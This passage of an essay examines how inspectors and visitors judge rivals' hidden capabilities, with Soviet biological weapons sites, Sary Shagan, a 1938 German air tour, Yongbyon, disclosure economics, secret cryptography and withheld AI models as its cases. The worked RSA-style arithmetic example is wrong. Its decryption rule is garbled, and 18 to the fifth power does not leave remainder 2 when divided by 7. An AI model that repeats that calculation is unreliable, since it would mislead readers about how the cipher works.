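American and British teams visited four Russian sites, the most they were allowed, in October 1993 and January 1994. The Russians defined a site by its legal owner, so a suspicious building next door with a different owner would have counted as another visit. Even so, at three of the sites the teams found signs of weapons work after 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for machines to fill munitions. At the fourth, Obolensk, they looked mainly for evidence that the staff had dismantled equipment.

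The Russians made their own visits in February and March 1994, to two plants of the American drug company Pfizer, a government animal disease laboratory, and a vaccine firm in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer plants had been built to produce anthrax during the Second World War and had long been derelict. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The Liverpool firm, with help from British officials, had little trouble showing the Russians what they asked to see.

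The process broke down over the military sites and Russia's past programmes. The United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own old programmes in April 1994. Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. By then the three sides were also arguing over time limits and the definition of a military facility, and they held no meetings after 1995. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. David Kelly also blames a shared loss of will, and points out that the last letter, from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, was never answered.

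No Western team ever entered the three main military laboratories under the agreement, and the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. They matter more than everything the visitors saw because, in Kelly's judgement, Biopreparat was at the edge of the programme and supplied expertise and a respectable front for work that the military controlled. The visitors learned enough about Biopreparat to establish that Moscow had cheated, but they could not establish that it had stopped.

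Foreign funding may have achieved more than inspection rights did. American and European governments paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to civilian work, which brought foreigners into the buildings for years. Leitenberg thinks this gave real assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate research. Kelly agrees that these projects built some confidence, but says they rarely revealed much about the past or gave convincing proof of present compliance.

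### What makes a laboratory hard to judge

All the Russian sites had dual-use equipment, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Scientists need a chamber full of airborne germs to test either a gas mask or a weapon. At Koltsovo, the hosts showed Davis a system for modelling how airborne particles drift over towns. They said it was for pollution research, and it could have been. AI developers can likewise train commercial and military models on the same chips.

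The visitors therefore relied heavily on whether the size of the programme fitted its stated purpose. Vaccine research could explain a few anthrax specialists much more easily than two thousand. Davis asked why a country would devote such resources to these particular diseases if it only wanted to understand them. The argument is weaker against a small programme, which a country could hide among legitimate projects of the same size.

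A host can also stop the work before visitors come. The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants ready to make thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of being ordered to, so a plant that was idle during a visit could still be part of the programme. Alibek believes that the Soviet Union had destroyed its stocks by the end of the 1980s and that Russia could have resumed production in two or three months. While he was closing production lines in 1990, a colleague was authorising new railway carriages to carry mobile production lines.

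After a shutdown, most of what remains is in people's heads and files. In August 1991 Alibek had his staff burn their instructions for making weapons, then found out that headquarters had kept copies. Many of Biopreparat's institute directors were still in their posts a decade later. Kelly took this as a reason to doubt Russia's commitment. It is weak evidence by itself, because those directors were also the people best able to run a civilian laboratory.

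Finally, inspectors need to recognize advanced work, and the people best able to recognize it are usually those doing it. The 1991 team was the first to inspect biological weapons sites. When scientists at Koltsovo discussed cloning smallpox DNA, Davis struggled to follow them and could not tell how much of the difficulty was deliberate. Alibek later met leading Western scientists who told him that nobody could reliably engineer viruses as weapons. An inspector who believed that would have had no reason to look for such work. Even an expert may be unable to tell a project's purpose from its content. Alibek's example is experiments on the smallpox vaccine virus, which is so closely related to smallpox that the results can also apply to smallpox.

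### The failed verification protocol

Many governments wanted to add inspections to the convention anyway. At a review conference in September 1991 they set up an expert group, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures on scientific and technical grounds. The group first met in 1992, and from 1995 governments negotiated a verification protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected it. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, argued that the draft would not make cheating easier to detect, would do little to deter it, and would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that governments knew Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

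The Russian visits of 1994 angered Pfizer, and that anger spread through the American drug industry. David Kelly counts the industry's hostility among the reasons for the rejection. He thinks the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have revealed any of Pfizer's secrets.

Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft was weak partly because its drafters had given way to American demands. Many American allies considered it the best text anyone could get. Some critics suspected that Washington mainly wanted to keep its own biodefence and intelligence work secret. The American objections also conflicted, since inspectors who see less of a company's secrets will usually detect less cheating.

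The technical objection is the strongest, and the Soviet case partly supports it. Kelly, who wanted better verification, concluded that no procedure yet devised could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. But a protocol that failed this very demanding test might still make cheating riskier, or give governments a legal way to request access when a defector named a site. Governments do not always use such rights, however. Mathews (2002) noted in *The OPCW at five* that, five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States suspected some members of cheating but preferred to raise its concerns privately rather than request a challenge inspection.

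In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the delegates suspended the meeting for a year. A decade later the British research group VERTIC still called verification a "missing component" of the convention, in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011). Governments returned to the subject in 2022 by creating a working group on compliance, verification and other topics. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

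## When do hosts want visitors to see the truth?

In July 1989, Soviet hosts took ten Americans into a secret laser laboratory and let them take more than a hundred photographs. The Pentagon had described the laser as a weapon, but it was feeble, and Moscow stood to gain if Americans found that out. Eighteen months later, Biopreparat's staff, who were hiding a weapons programme, slowed their Western visitors with speeches and heavy lunches.

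### A weak laser at Sary Shagan

Sary Shagan, beside Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, was the main Soviet testing ground for defence against aircraft and missiles. In 1985 the US departments of defence and state published an artist's drawing of a powerful beam rising from one of its buildings. Lasers there could serve "in an antisatellite role today" and possibly against missiles later, according to the caption. President Reagan was then asking Congress to pay for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and evidence of a Soviet lead helped his case. That November a senior Soviet defence official also acknowledged laser "experiments and tests" against orbiting satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

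The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that favoured arms control, organised the visit with Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The visitors included three members of Congress, two newspaper reporters and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who later called it a "glasnost" tour, after Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness (Kurakawa and von Hippel 2020, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*). They were the first foreigners to enter the complex (Los Angeles Times, *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*).

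Conditions for the visit were poor. In his own account, printed as a box in Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, von Hippel writes that the Soviet side confirmed the visit only after the group had arrived in the country, so no laser specialist was with them. Travel took most of the day and left about three hours on site.

The visitors found two laser systems feeding one beam. The first was a set of 19 small ruby lasers with a combined average output of about 100 watts. The second was a carbon dioxide laser that the hosts rated at 20 kilowatts. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel 1989) reports that only one or two kilowatts of that reached the beam director, the movable mirrors that aim the light at the sky. The Americans had expected something like the two-megawatt laser at their White Sands test site in New Mexico, which was a hundred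 times as powerful as the carbon dioxide laser and at least a thousand times as powerful as the beam that reached the director.

The visitors measured none of this, and the power ratings came from the hosts. But the equipment limited how far the hosts could have lied. The carbon dioxide laser was about the size of a 25-kilowatt model that an American company sold to industry. Light from any hidden laser could have reached the beam director only by way of a single uncooled mirror, 30 centimetres wide and exposed to dust. In a high-power beam, dust on a mirror heats up and burns through the coating.

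Von Hippel also calculated that the beam would be much weaker than sunlight when it reached a satellite, even if all 20 kilowatts left the building and the optics were perfect. Light leaving a mirror of diameter d spreads into a cone with a half-angle of about 1.22 × wavelength ÷ d. For this laser's wavelength, 10.6 millionths of a metre, and a 30-centimetre mirror, the half-angle is about 43 millionths of a radian. At an altitude of 400 kilometres, the beam would be about 34 metres across and cover about 930 square metres. Each square metre would receive about 21 watts, compared with about 1,360 from the sun.

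The engineers said they used the lasers a few times a week to measure the distance to aircraft. They had also tried to track a satellite fitted with a special reflector, most recently in August 1988, but had failed to keep tracking it. Representative Jim Olin, a former electrical engineer, concluded that the laser "doesn't represent any threat as a weapon".

Pentagon spokesman Rick Oborn said there was "no change in our estimate" and that the visitors' videotape confirmed what the Pentagon had been saying for four years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). He still thought the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said it was injudicious to declare the centre harmless after a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger effort.

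Oborn's claim is hard to defend if he meant that the beam could burn a satellite, but easier if he meant that it could blind one, because a camera pointing at a laser collects and focuses the light. When the US Army tested the White Sands laser against an American satellite in 1997, a companion laser of about 30 watts was enough to dazzle the satellite's sensor. But Soviet engineers who could not keep their beam on a cooperating satellite would have had trouble dazzling an American one.

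Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. The Pentagon was asking for $94.5 million that year for its own anti-satellite weapons and cited the Soviet threat to justify the request. Von Hippel guessed that Sary Shagan had brought the American missile defence programme an extra $10 billion. Moscow wanted Congress to stop paying for that programme, and it helped whenever Americans stopped believing in a Soviet threat.

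### What the visit left open

The Americans' claim about the site was well supported. They went to the building that the accusers had named, and American intelligence confirmed from their photographs that it was the right one.

Their finding covered only the facility they visited. CIA analysts told the group afterwards that Sary Shagan might have a "facility B" for laser research. Another suspected site was in the mountains above Dushanbe, in Tajikistan. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989) reported that the hosts refused to discuss laser work elsewhere or open it to the visitors. The Dushanbe site turned out to be a station for watching satellites through telescopes, so at least one suspicion was wrong.

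Some suspicions about the Soviet programme were justified. Velikhov's article describes a government that listened to its scientists, stopped its directed-energy weapons programme around 1972, and turned down a plan for space-based interceptors after a heated debate that began around 1980. The article does not mention Polyus, a spacecraft that the Soviet Union launched in May 1987 and that failed to reach orbit. Polyus was a test model of a station meant to destroy satellites with a laser of about a megawatt, though it did not carry the laser. Even a month at Sary Shagan might not have revealed it to the visitors.

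The hosts did volunteer something embarrassing, an empty underground hall about a kilometre from the lasers, some 70 metres long and fitted with blast doors. They explained that the Soviet Union had begun building it around 1970 for a high-powered laser, possibly powered by electrical pulses from chemical explosions, and had given up early on. This made their account more believable, since hosts trying to hide any interest in laser weapons would have kept the hall shut. But it supports only the claim that the project at Sary Shagan had failed, which suited Moscow in 1989.

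### Vuillemin in Germany, 1938

In August 1938, German hosts wanted a visitor to overestimate their air force. Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, an ally of France, and General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air staff, toured the German air force as a guest from 16 to 21 August. The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) welcomed his friendly reception as a relief from less agreeable news of Germany.

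Between the wars, Germany misled foreigners about its aircraft for nearly twenty years. In the 1920s it hid them, because the Versailles Treaty forbade it an air force. After Hitler announced the new air force in 1935, it exaggerated its air strength. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon 2018) describes mass flights of transport aircraft repainted to look like new bombers, accompanied by fighters that still lacked suitable weapons. The Dornier 17 bomber that outpaced foreign fighters at air shows was a hand-built model, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. The Germans also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour, and he told Allied officials that fighting Germany would be foolhardy.

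The details of what Vuillemin saw come from weaker sources. According to the blog post *German disinformation operations* (2012), his hosts flew the same aircraft from airfield to airfield ahead of him, so he counted them repeatedly. The pilot of a German transport carrying him reportedly slowed almost to stalling speed just as a new fighter flew past at full throttle. The post lists among its sources a book by David Irving, whom a British judge found in 2000 to have deliberately distorted historical evidence. Other accounts usually identify the fighter as the Heinkel 100, which never went into mass production.

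German records show how much a tour of parked aircraft could hide. On 1 August 1938 only 49% of the air force's bombers were fit to fly, and it had 378 fully trained bomber crews instead of the planned 1,409. German factories did build 3,350 combat aircraft that year, so the force was real and growing, and French officers knew that their own air force had suffered from years of neglect. Vuillemin was right that Germany was ahead, but his hosts misled him about the size of its lead and how soon Germany could use it.

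He went home and told his government that the French air force would last barely two weeks. The French foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, soon warned the German ambassador that an attack on Czechoslovakia would mean war, but begged Germany not to put France in that position. In September, France and Britain agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Czech borderlands.

Vuillemin's visit was only one influence on that decision. Édouard Daladier, the prime minister, had heard the general's warning, yet in early September he told the American ambassador, Bullitt, that France would attack at once if a German soldier crossed the Czech border (Bullitt 1938, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). In a later telegram Bullitt reported that Bonnet was wondering whether Hitler trusted his air force enough to risk war. British military chiefs had warned about German bombers long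 before August, and memories of the First World War weighed on both governments. The tour seems to have deepened an existing fear.

The German air force also misled Hitler. In July 1939, two months before he went to war, it showed him its latest aircraft at the Rechlin test centre. According to the blog, they were experimental models or had special equipment that factories could not mass-produce. Hermann Göring, the air force's commander, complained in 1942 that professional magicians were bunglers by comparison.

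### Hecker at Yongbyon, 2010

North Korea also wanted to look strong when it showed Siegfried Hecker its centrifuges, and Hecker had better reason than Vuillemin to believe what he saw. Hecker is a former director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On an earlier visit, in January 2004, his hosts had handed him a glass jar containing about 200 grams of plutonium metal. He told them the metal did not prove they could make a working bomb.

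On 12 November 2010, Hecker and two Stanford colleagues visited Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, where their hosts led them into a building once used to make reactor fuel. From a viewing gallery they saw long rows of centrifuges. The hosts said there were 2,000 and that they had begun installing them in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the last international inspectors and American monitors from the site. The United States had accused North Korea of secret enrichment since 2002, and North Korea had announced in 2009 that it was working on enrichment, but outsiders had not known about this hall. Hecker wrote in his trip report, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), that the control room was astonishingly modern.

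Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, and his hosts hurried him through. They said that the plant made low-enriched fuel for a power reactor they were building next to it. Hecker calculated that, at its stated capacity and after some replumbing, the plant could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb.

His visit established that North Korea could build an enrichment plant. It was also evidence of hidden sites elsewhere, because installing 2,000 centrifuges in eighteen months would have required practice with smaller numbers. In 2018 independent analysts identified a suspected second plant at Kangson, near the capital. A visitor who had seen only the rest of Yongbyon in 2010 and reported no enrichment would have been wrong about both Yongbyon and the country as a whole.

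Hecker's hosts and Vuillemin's had the same motive, but only the display Hecker saw was good evidence, because it would have been harder to fake. Let s be the chance that a host with the capability would put on the display, and f the chance that a host without it could put on an equally convincing one. The likelihood ratio of the display is s ÷ f. If s is 50% and f is 1% for a hall full of centrifuges, a 20% estimate that the host has the capability rises to about 93%. If f is instead 40%, as it might be for rows of aircraft that can fly on to the next airfield overnight, the estimate rises only to about 24%.

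A visit with no display changes the estimate much less. With the same figures, s at 50% and f at 1%, it lowers the estimate from 20% to about 11%. Even that drop assumes a host that likes to show off its strength. If the host wants to seem weak, s will be close to zero, and a visit with no display will barely lower the estimate.

### Why silence can look like guilt

Economists have studied when people who hold good evidence will produce it, and what others should conclude when they don't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, Grossman in a paper on product warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In their argument, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot forge the proof.

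The argument also applies to a host that wants outsiders to think it harmless. In a simple model, each possible host has a score from 0, the most dangerous, to 100, the most harmless, and all scores are equally likely. Each host can either open its sites and prove its score or refuse.

1. Suppose every host refuses. Outsiders learn nothing and assume the average, 50.
2. Any host with a score above 50 now does better by opening its sites. Only hosts between 0 and 50 still refuse, and outsiders assume an average of 25 for them.
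3. Hosts between 25 and 50 now do better by opening too. The average for those that refuse falls to 12.5.
4. This continues until only the very worst host has nothing to gain by opening, and outsiders treat any refusal as the worst possible news.

Economists use the term unravelling for what happens when those with good news disclose it and observers grow more suspicious of those who stay silent. Something similar happened in 1989. Soviet secrecy had allowed the Pentagon to assume the worst about Sary Shagan, and the Soviet hosts responded by showing that the truth was better. Thomas Cochran, who led the American group, told a Soviet reporter that the visits would have been unnecessary if Moscow had published the sort of data Washington did. The sites that stayed closed then came under more suspicion, as the theory predicts.

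Unravelling needs several conditions, and rival states often fail to meet them. One is that outsiders know the host could prove its case if it wanted to. Ronald Dye dropped this condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about company managers who may have nothing to report. Investors who hear nothing can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

Let u be the chance that a host has no proof to offer. Such hosts have an average score of 50. Hosts that do have proof will hide any score below some threshold t, and those in hiding have an average score of t/2. Outsiders see one silent group containing both, and assume its average. The threshold is the score at which a host is indifferent between proof and silence, so t must equal that average:

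t = [u × 50 + (1 − u) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 × √u ÷ (1 + √u). If u is 25%, the threshold is about 33, and a third of the hosts that could prove their score choose not to. These make up half of the silent hosts, and the other half cannot prove their score. If u is 1%, the threshold is about 9. Silence again implies the lowest possible score only when u is zero.

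Hosts in arms control often lack proof of their innocence. A government may have destroyed its weapons without keeping records, as Iraq did with some of its stocks in 1991, or it may not know what its own companies or armed forces have built. If an honest host might be in either position, a host's failure to prove its innocence is only moderate evidence against it.

Opening a site can also harm the host by revealing a trade secret or the location of an unrelated military unit. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small loss from disclosure stops the unravelling early. If a host loses 10 points on the same scale by opening its sites, every host below 20 stays silent, including some that are only a little worse than those that open.

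Outsiders must also know whether the host wants to seem stronger or weaker than it is. Germany clearly wanted to seem stronger in 1938, so Vuillemin should have discounted the rows of bombers. The motive is less clear for a Chinese AI developer. A company looking for customers and investors gains by seeming close to the frontier, but a Chinese government that wanted American companies to slow down as much as possible under Amodei's proposal would gain if China seemed further behind. A visitor who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell whether a modest-looking laboratory is really modest or whether a confident engineer is boasting.

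### Why a weak state may refuse

Some hosts with nothing to hide are still worse off if visitors see the truth. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled this in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a large power faces a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspection. The large power may hold back from attacking if it is unsure, which protects small powers that have no weapons.

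Suppose a large power would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed rival and lose 9 by attacking an armed one. If p is its estimate of the probability that the rival is armed, attacking is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 9, or when p is below 10%. An unarmed rival is therefore safe if the estimate is 20%. The scripted tour described earlier would lower the estimate to 19%, and the partial inspection would lower it to 14%, so the rival would still be safe after either one. The thorough inspection would lower it to 4.5%, and the rival would then be open to attack because it had shown that it was probably unarmed. A host in this position can welcome guided tours and still have good reason to refuse a thorough inspection.

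Baliga and Sjöström conclude that forcing a small power to reveal whether it has weapons could push it to build them, because keeping others guessing is a substitute for being armed. Ambiguity also hurts the large power, which can't tell which small powers it could safely confront. Israel has used ambiguity differently, to keep the weapons it built at Dimona while avoiding the diplomatic consequences of admitting to them.

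The protection fails against an attacker who fears the weapons more than the retaliation. A government that goes to war to stop a rival from arming is more likely to attack as p rises, so doubt puts the rival in danger. Saddam Hussein had reason to worry about both kinds of enemy, which may be why his signals were so hard to read.

The Soviet Union had a weakness of this kind to hide in the 1950s. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage, and later boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, using the first good satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far below what many in Washington had feared. Khrushchev had been hiding how far behind he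 was, so any American who took his refusal as a sign of Soviet strength was mistaken.

### Transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman extend the problem to agreements between rivals of any size in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They start with the puzzle of why such agreements are so rare. Two states that arm against each other usually end up poorer than if both had armed less, and about as secure, so they should be able to make a deal.

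One explanation is that a deal needs enough monitoring for each side to notice if the other cheats, but inspectors who check compliance also learn something about what the host has, where it keeps it and how it might be destroyed. A rival can use that knowledge to plan an attack or build the right countermeasure. A deal is therefore possible only if inspections can reveal enough to detect cheating without making the host less safe than it would be with no agreement.

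The minimum access inspectors need to detect cheating rises when the forbidden activity is easy to hide or when cheating would bring quick gains. The maximum access a host can safely allow falls when it has few forces or would be in serious danger if a rival learned where they were. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after 1991, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

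The theory explains refusals well, but perhaps too easily, because almost any government can say that inspection would endanger its security, and outsiders can seldom check whether it believes this. A cheating state will make the same complaint as a frightened one. Under Coe and Vaynman's argument, refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt, but it is not evidence of innocence.

Rivals can sometimes widen the gap between the minimum and the maximum by choosing what to open. In December 1989, five months after the trip to Sary Shagan, ten Soviet scientists and arms negotiators toured a laser test site in California belonging to TRW, an American defence company. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989) reported that the two governments had planned the visit for months and that Washington hoped it would help win agreement to regular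 laboratory visits under a missile defence treaty. Unlike Velikhov or the Germans, Washington was opening one laboratory in the hope of seeing many Soviet ones, and it had reason to pick a site it could safely show.

Counting a missile does not make it less useful to its owner, though it may make it easier to hit, whereas a research method can lose much of its value once a rival understands it. An inspector at an AI laboratory might memorize a decisive algorithm, so fear of espionage could lead hosts to allow much less transparency than the Americans got at Sary Shagan.

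## What if the most advanced work is kept secret?

Anyone with a decisive research method has good reason to keep it secret. Withheld work is any existing result or system that a state has classified or a company has kept private. Because of such work, visitors cannot assume that what they see is all that exists, whether the host or their own side is hiding the work.

Sometimes the host keeps visitors away from work they would understand at once, as Israel did with the separation plant at Dimona. Wider access would solve that problem. At other times a foreign intelligence service knows about work that is hidden from the public, as with Biopreparat after Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Its officials may let a visitor's mistaken report stand to protect their source, so their silence does not confirm the report.

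Access helps much less when the visitors' own side has not yet made the discovery, because the visitors may see the work without recognizing its significance. Cryptography has unusually clear examples of secret discoveries, because secret and open researchers reached the same results separately and the secret researchers later disclosed when they had reached theirs.

### Encryption without a shared key

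Until the 1970s cryptographers believed that two people could not communicate securely unless they first shared a secret key, so armed forces had to distribute keys in vast quantities. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, believed it too. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had a reason to look for something so clearly impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime telephone company report, in which the receiver of a call hid the speaker's voice by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. The receiver needed no key because he had added the noise himself. One night in bed Ellis asked whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle. He described the proof in a secret paper in January 1970.

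Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private and gives out their product N. To encrypt a message M, the sender raises M to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily recover M from that remainder, but working out P and Q from a large N is very hard.

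For example, if P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35, and the message 2 is encrypted as the remainder of 2^35 divided by 35, which is 18. To decrypt it, the recipient needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by P and divided by Q − 1. Here that number is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. The recipient raises 18 to the fifth power and divides by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. A visitor to GCHQ in 1974 would have had to find and understand a secret that fits on one page.

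Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly in the United States, proposed the same idea in June 1976 and published a workable scheme that November. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ announced its earlier work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed GCHQ's claims.

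GCHQ's American ally, the National Security Agency (NSA), had known all along. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the agency's own historical centre, reports that an NSA official wrote a damage assessment in October 1976. In 1979 an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, worried that others would spread ideas "which formerly were known (as we suppose) only to us". The agency could only suppose this, because it had no way to check whether Moscow had found the same thing and also kept quiet.

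In 1982 Diffie went to see Ellis, whom the NSA had warned that his visitor was "completely uncleared". They drank three pints of strong cider each in a Cheltenham pub, and Ellis at first denied even being a cryptographer. When Diffie asked how he had come to invent the method, Ellis answered, "that is what you did". Ellis reported afterwards that he had learned something and given away practically nothing. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that he told Diffie "you did more with it than we did", which comes close to a confession. Diffie had evidently been tipped off, because he put the question to the right man. But he left without proof, and the public did not learn of Ellis's work for another fifteen years.

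Secret work is not always far ahead of published work. GCHQ's Malcolm Williamson wrote up his simplest scheme for agreeing on a key in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, though he had thought of it much earlier. Ellis acknowledges that nobody doing secret work had anticipated one major family of published schemes, which later proved weak.

### A published cipher with an unpublished reason

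In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages sent by cash machines. The cipher IBM designed became an American national standard in 1977, as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the complete algorithm, but IBM did not publish the reasons for its design choices.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines pieces of the message with pieces of the secret key, then looks up the results in eight fixed tables. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker has pairs of messages encrypted that differ in a known way. Because the cipher combines both messages with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference between them, and the attacker knows what difference enters the tables. Some input differences lead to particular output differences more often than chance would predict. By following the most likely sequence of differences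 through the rounds and comparing many encrypted pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and built DES to resist it. Of the 32 pairs of inputs to a table that share a given difference, the designers allowed no more than eight to produce the same output difference. Coppersmith, a member of the team, explains that they kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the technique worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

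Outsiders noticed that IBM was withholding something, and many wrongly guessed that it was a hidden weakness that would let the government read everyone's messages. The design was in fact stronger than they could see. In the terms used earlier, researchers had complete coverage but poor recognition. They could examine all of DES, yet it took thirteen years for a general account of the attack to appear in the open literature, in 1990.

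Once outside researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, they could understand the design of DES. In a conference report from August 1990, preserved by Tech Insider, the writer pointed out that the attack was faster than trying every key when DES had fifteen rounds but not when it had sixteen, the number IBM had chosen. The writer concluded that the designers had known about the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli researchers who had rediscovered it, also found that almost any change to DES made the cipher weaker.

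Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that they asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack IBM's team had known, and that he refused to say.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in the open | Secret revealed | Lead over open research | Time kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years | 28 years |
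| A practical method (Cocks, later RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 1992 | 16 years | 18 years |

These cases eventually became public, so they may not be typical. They do show that a secret lead can last several years when the discovery is an idea and the people who have it work for an organisation that gains from secrecy. Building a frontier AI model takes ideas too, but it also takes many chips, which are harder to hide.

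### The chip machine in Shenzhen

A recent case of withheld work concerns the machines that make such chips. Manufacturers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. ASML has never delivered one to a customer in China. In April 2025 its chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, and analysts commonly estimated that China would need a decade to match Western chipmaking.

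By then China already had a prototype. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a team including former ASML engineers had finished it early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work, even with old colleagues they recognised. They were told that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, kept its teams isolated from one another.

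The prototype filled most of a factory floor, while ASML's most advanced model is about the size of a school bus. The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light, but it had not made a single working chip, mainly because the researchers could not obtain mirrors and other optics as precise as those ASML buys from the German firm Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A 2026 Reuters report carried by Euronext still described the machine as years from production.

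The account rests largely on two anonymous people, and Chinese authorities did not comment. It is still fairly credible, because other sources confirmed parts of it and the two people said the machine was crude and had serious faults, which someone trying to impress foreigners would probably have left out.

Anyone who said in 2025 that China could not make chips with EUV light was right. The forecasts are in doubt, but they may still prove correct, since ASML took eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China, however, can copy a machine that already works. In the terms of the opening section, the country claim held, but the capacity claim became much less certain.

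Outsiders had some clues. A Chinese institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists, and a group led by a former ASML expert filed eight patents on EUV light sources in eighteen months. These clues confirmed that China was trying hard but didn't show how far it had got. Outsiders learned of the prototype because insiders talked, as happened with Biopreparat.

### Stronger models than the public can use

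American AI companies also hold back some of their best work, though much more openly. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, reports that by mid-year the company had kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months, and that the US government had delayed or restricted other new models. It raises the concern that such delays, though meant for safety, widen the gap between the models inside the companies and those everyone else can use.

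Comparisons between countries usually leave out secret models. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, so people often use such figures as a rough measure of the American lead, though the figures cover only models that outsiders can test.

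Let G be the lead as measured on released models, a the number of months by which the best withheld American model is ahead of the best released one, and c the same figure for China. The true lead is then

L = G + a − c

If the best released Chinese model is four months behind the best released American one, and American companies are also holding back four months of progress, the actual American lead is eight months when China withholds nothing. For China to be secretly ahead, its best hidden model would have to be more than eight months ahead of anything it has released. People who suspect a hidden Chinese model often compare it with the American models on sale, and so overlook the progress American companies are holding back.

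Outsiders can learn something about a withheld model without an inspection if its results are made public. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a margin that grows as a power of n. OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

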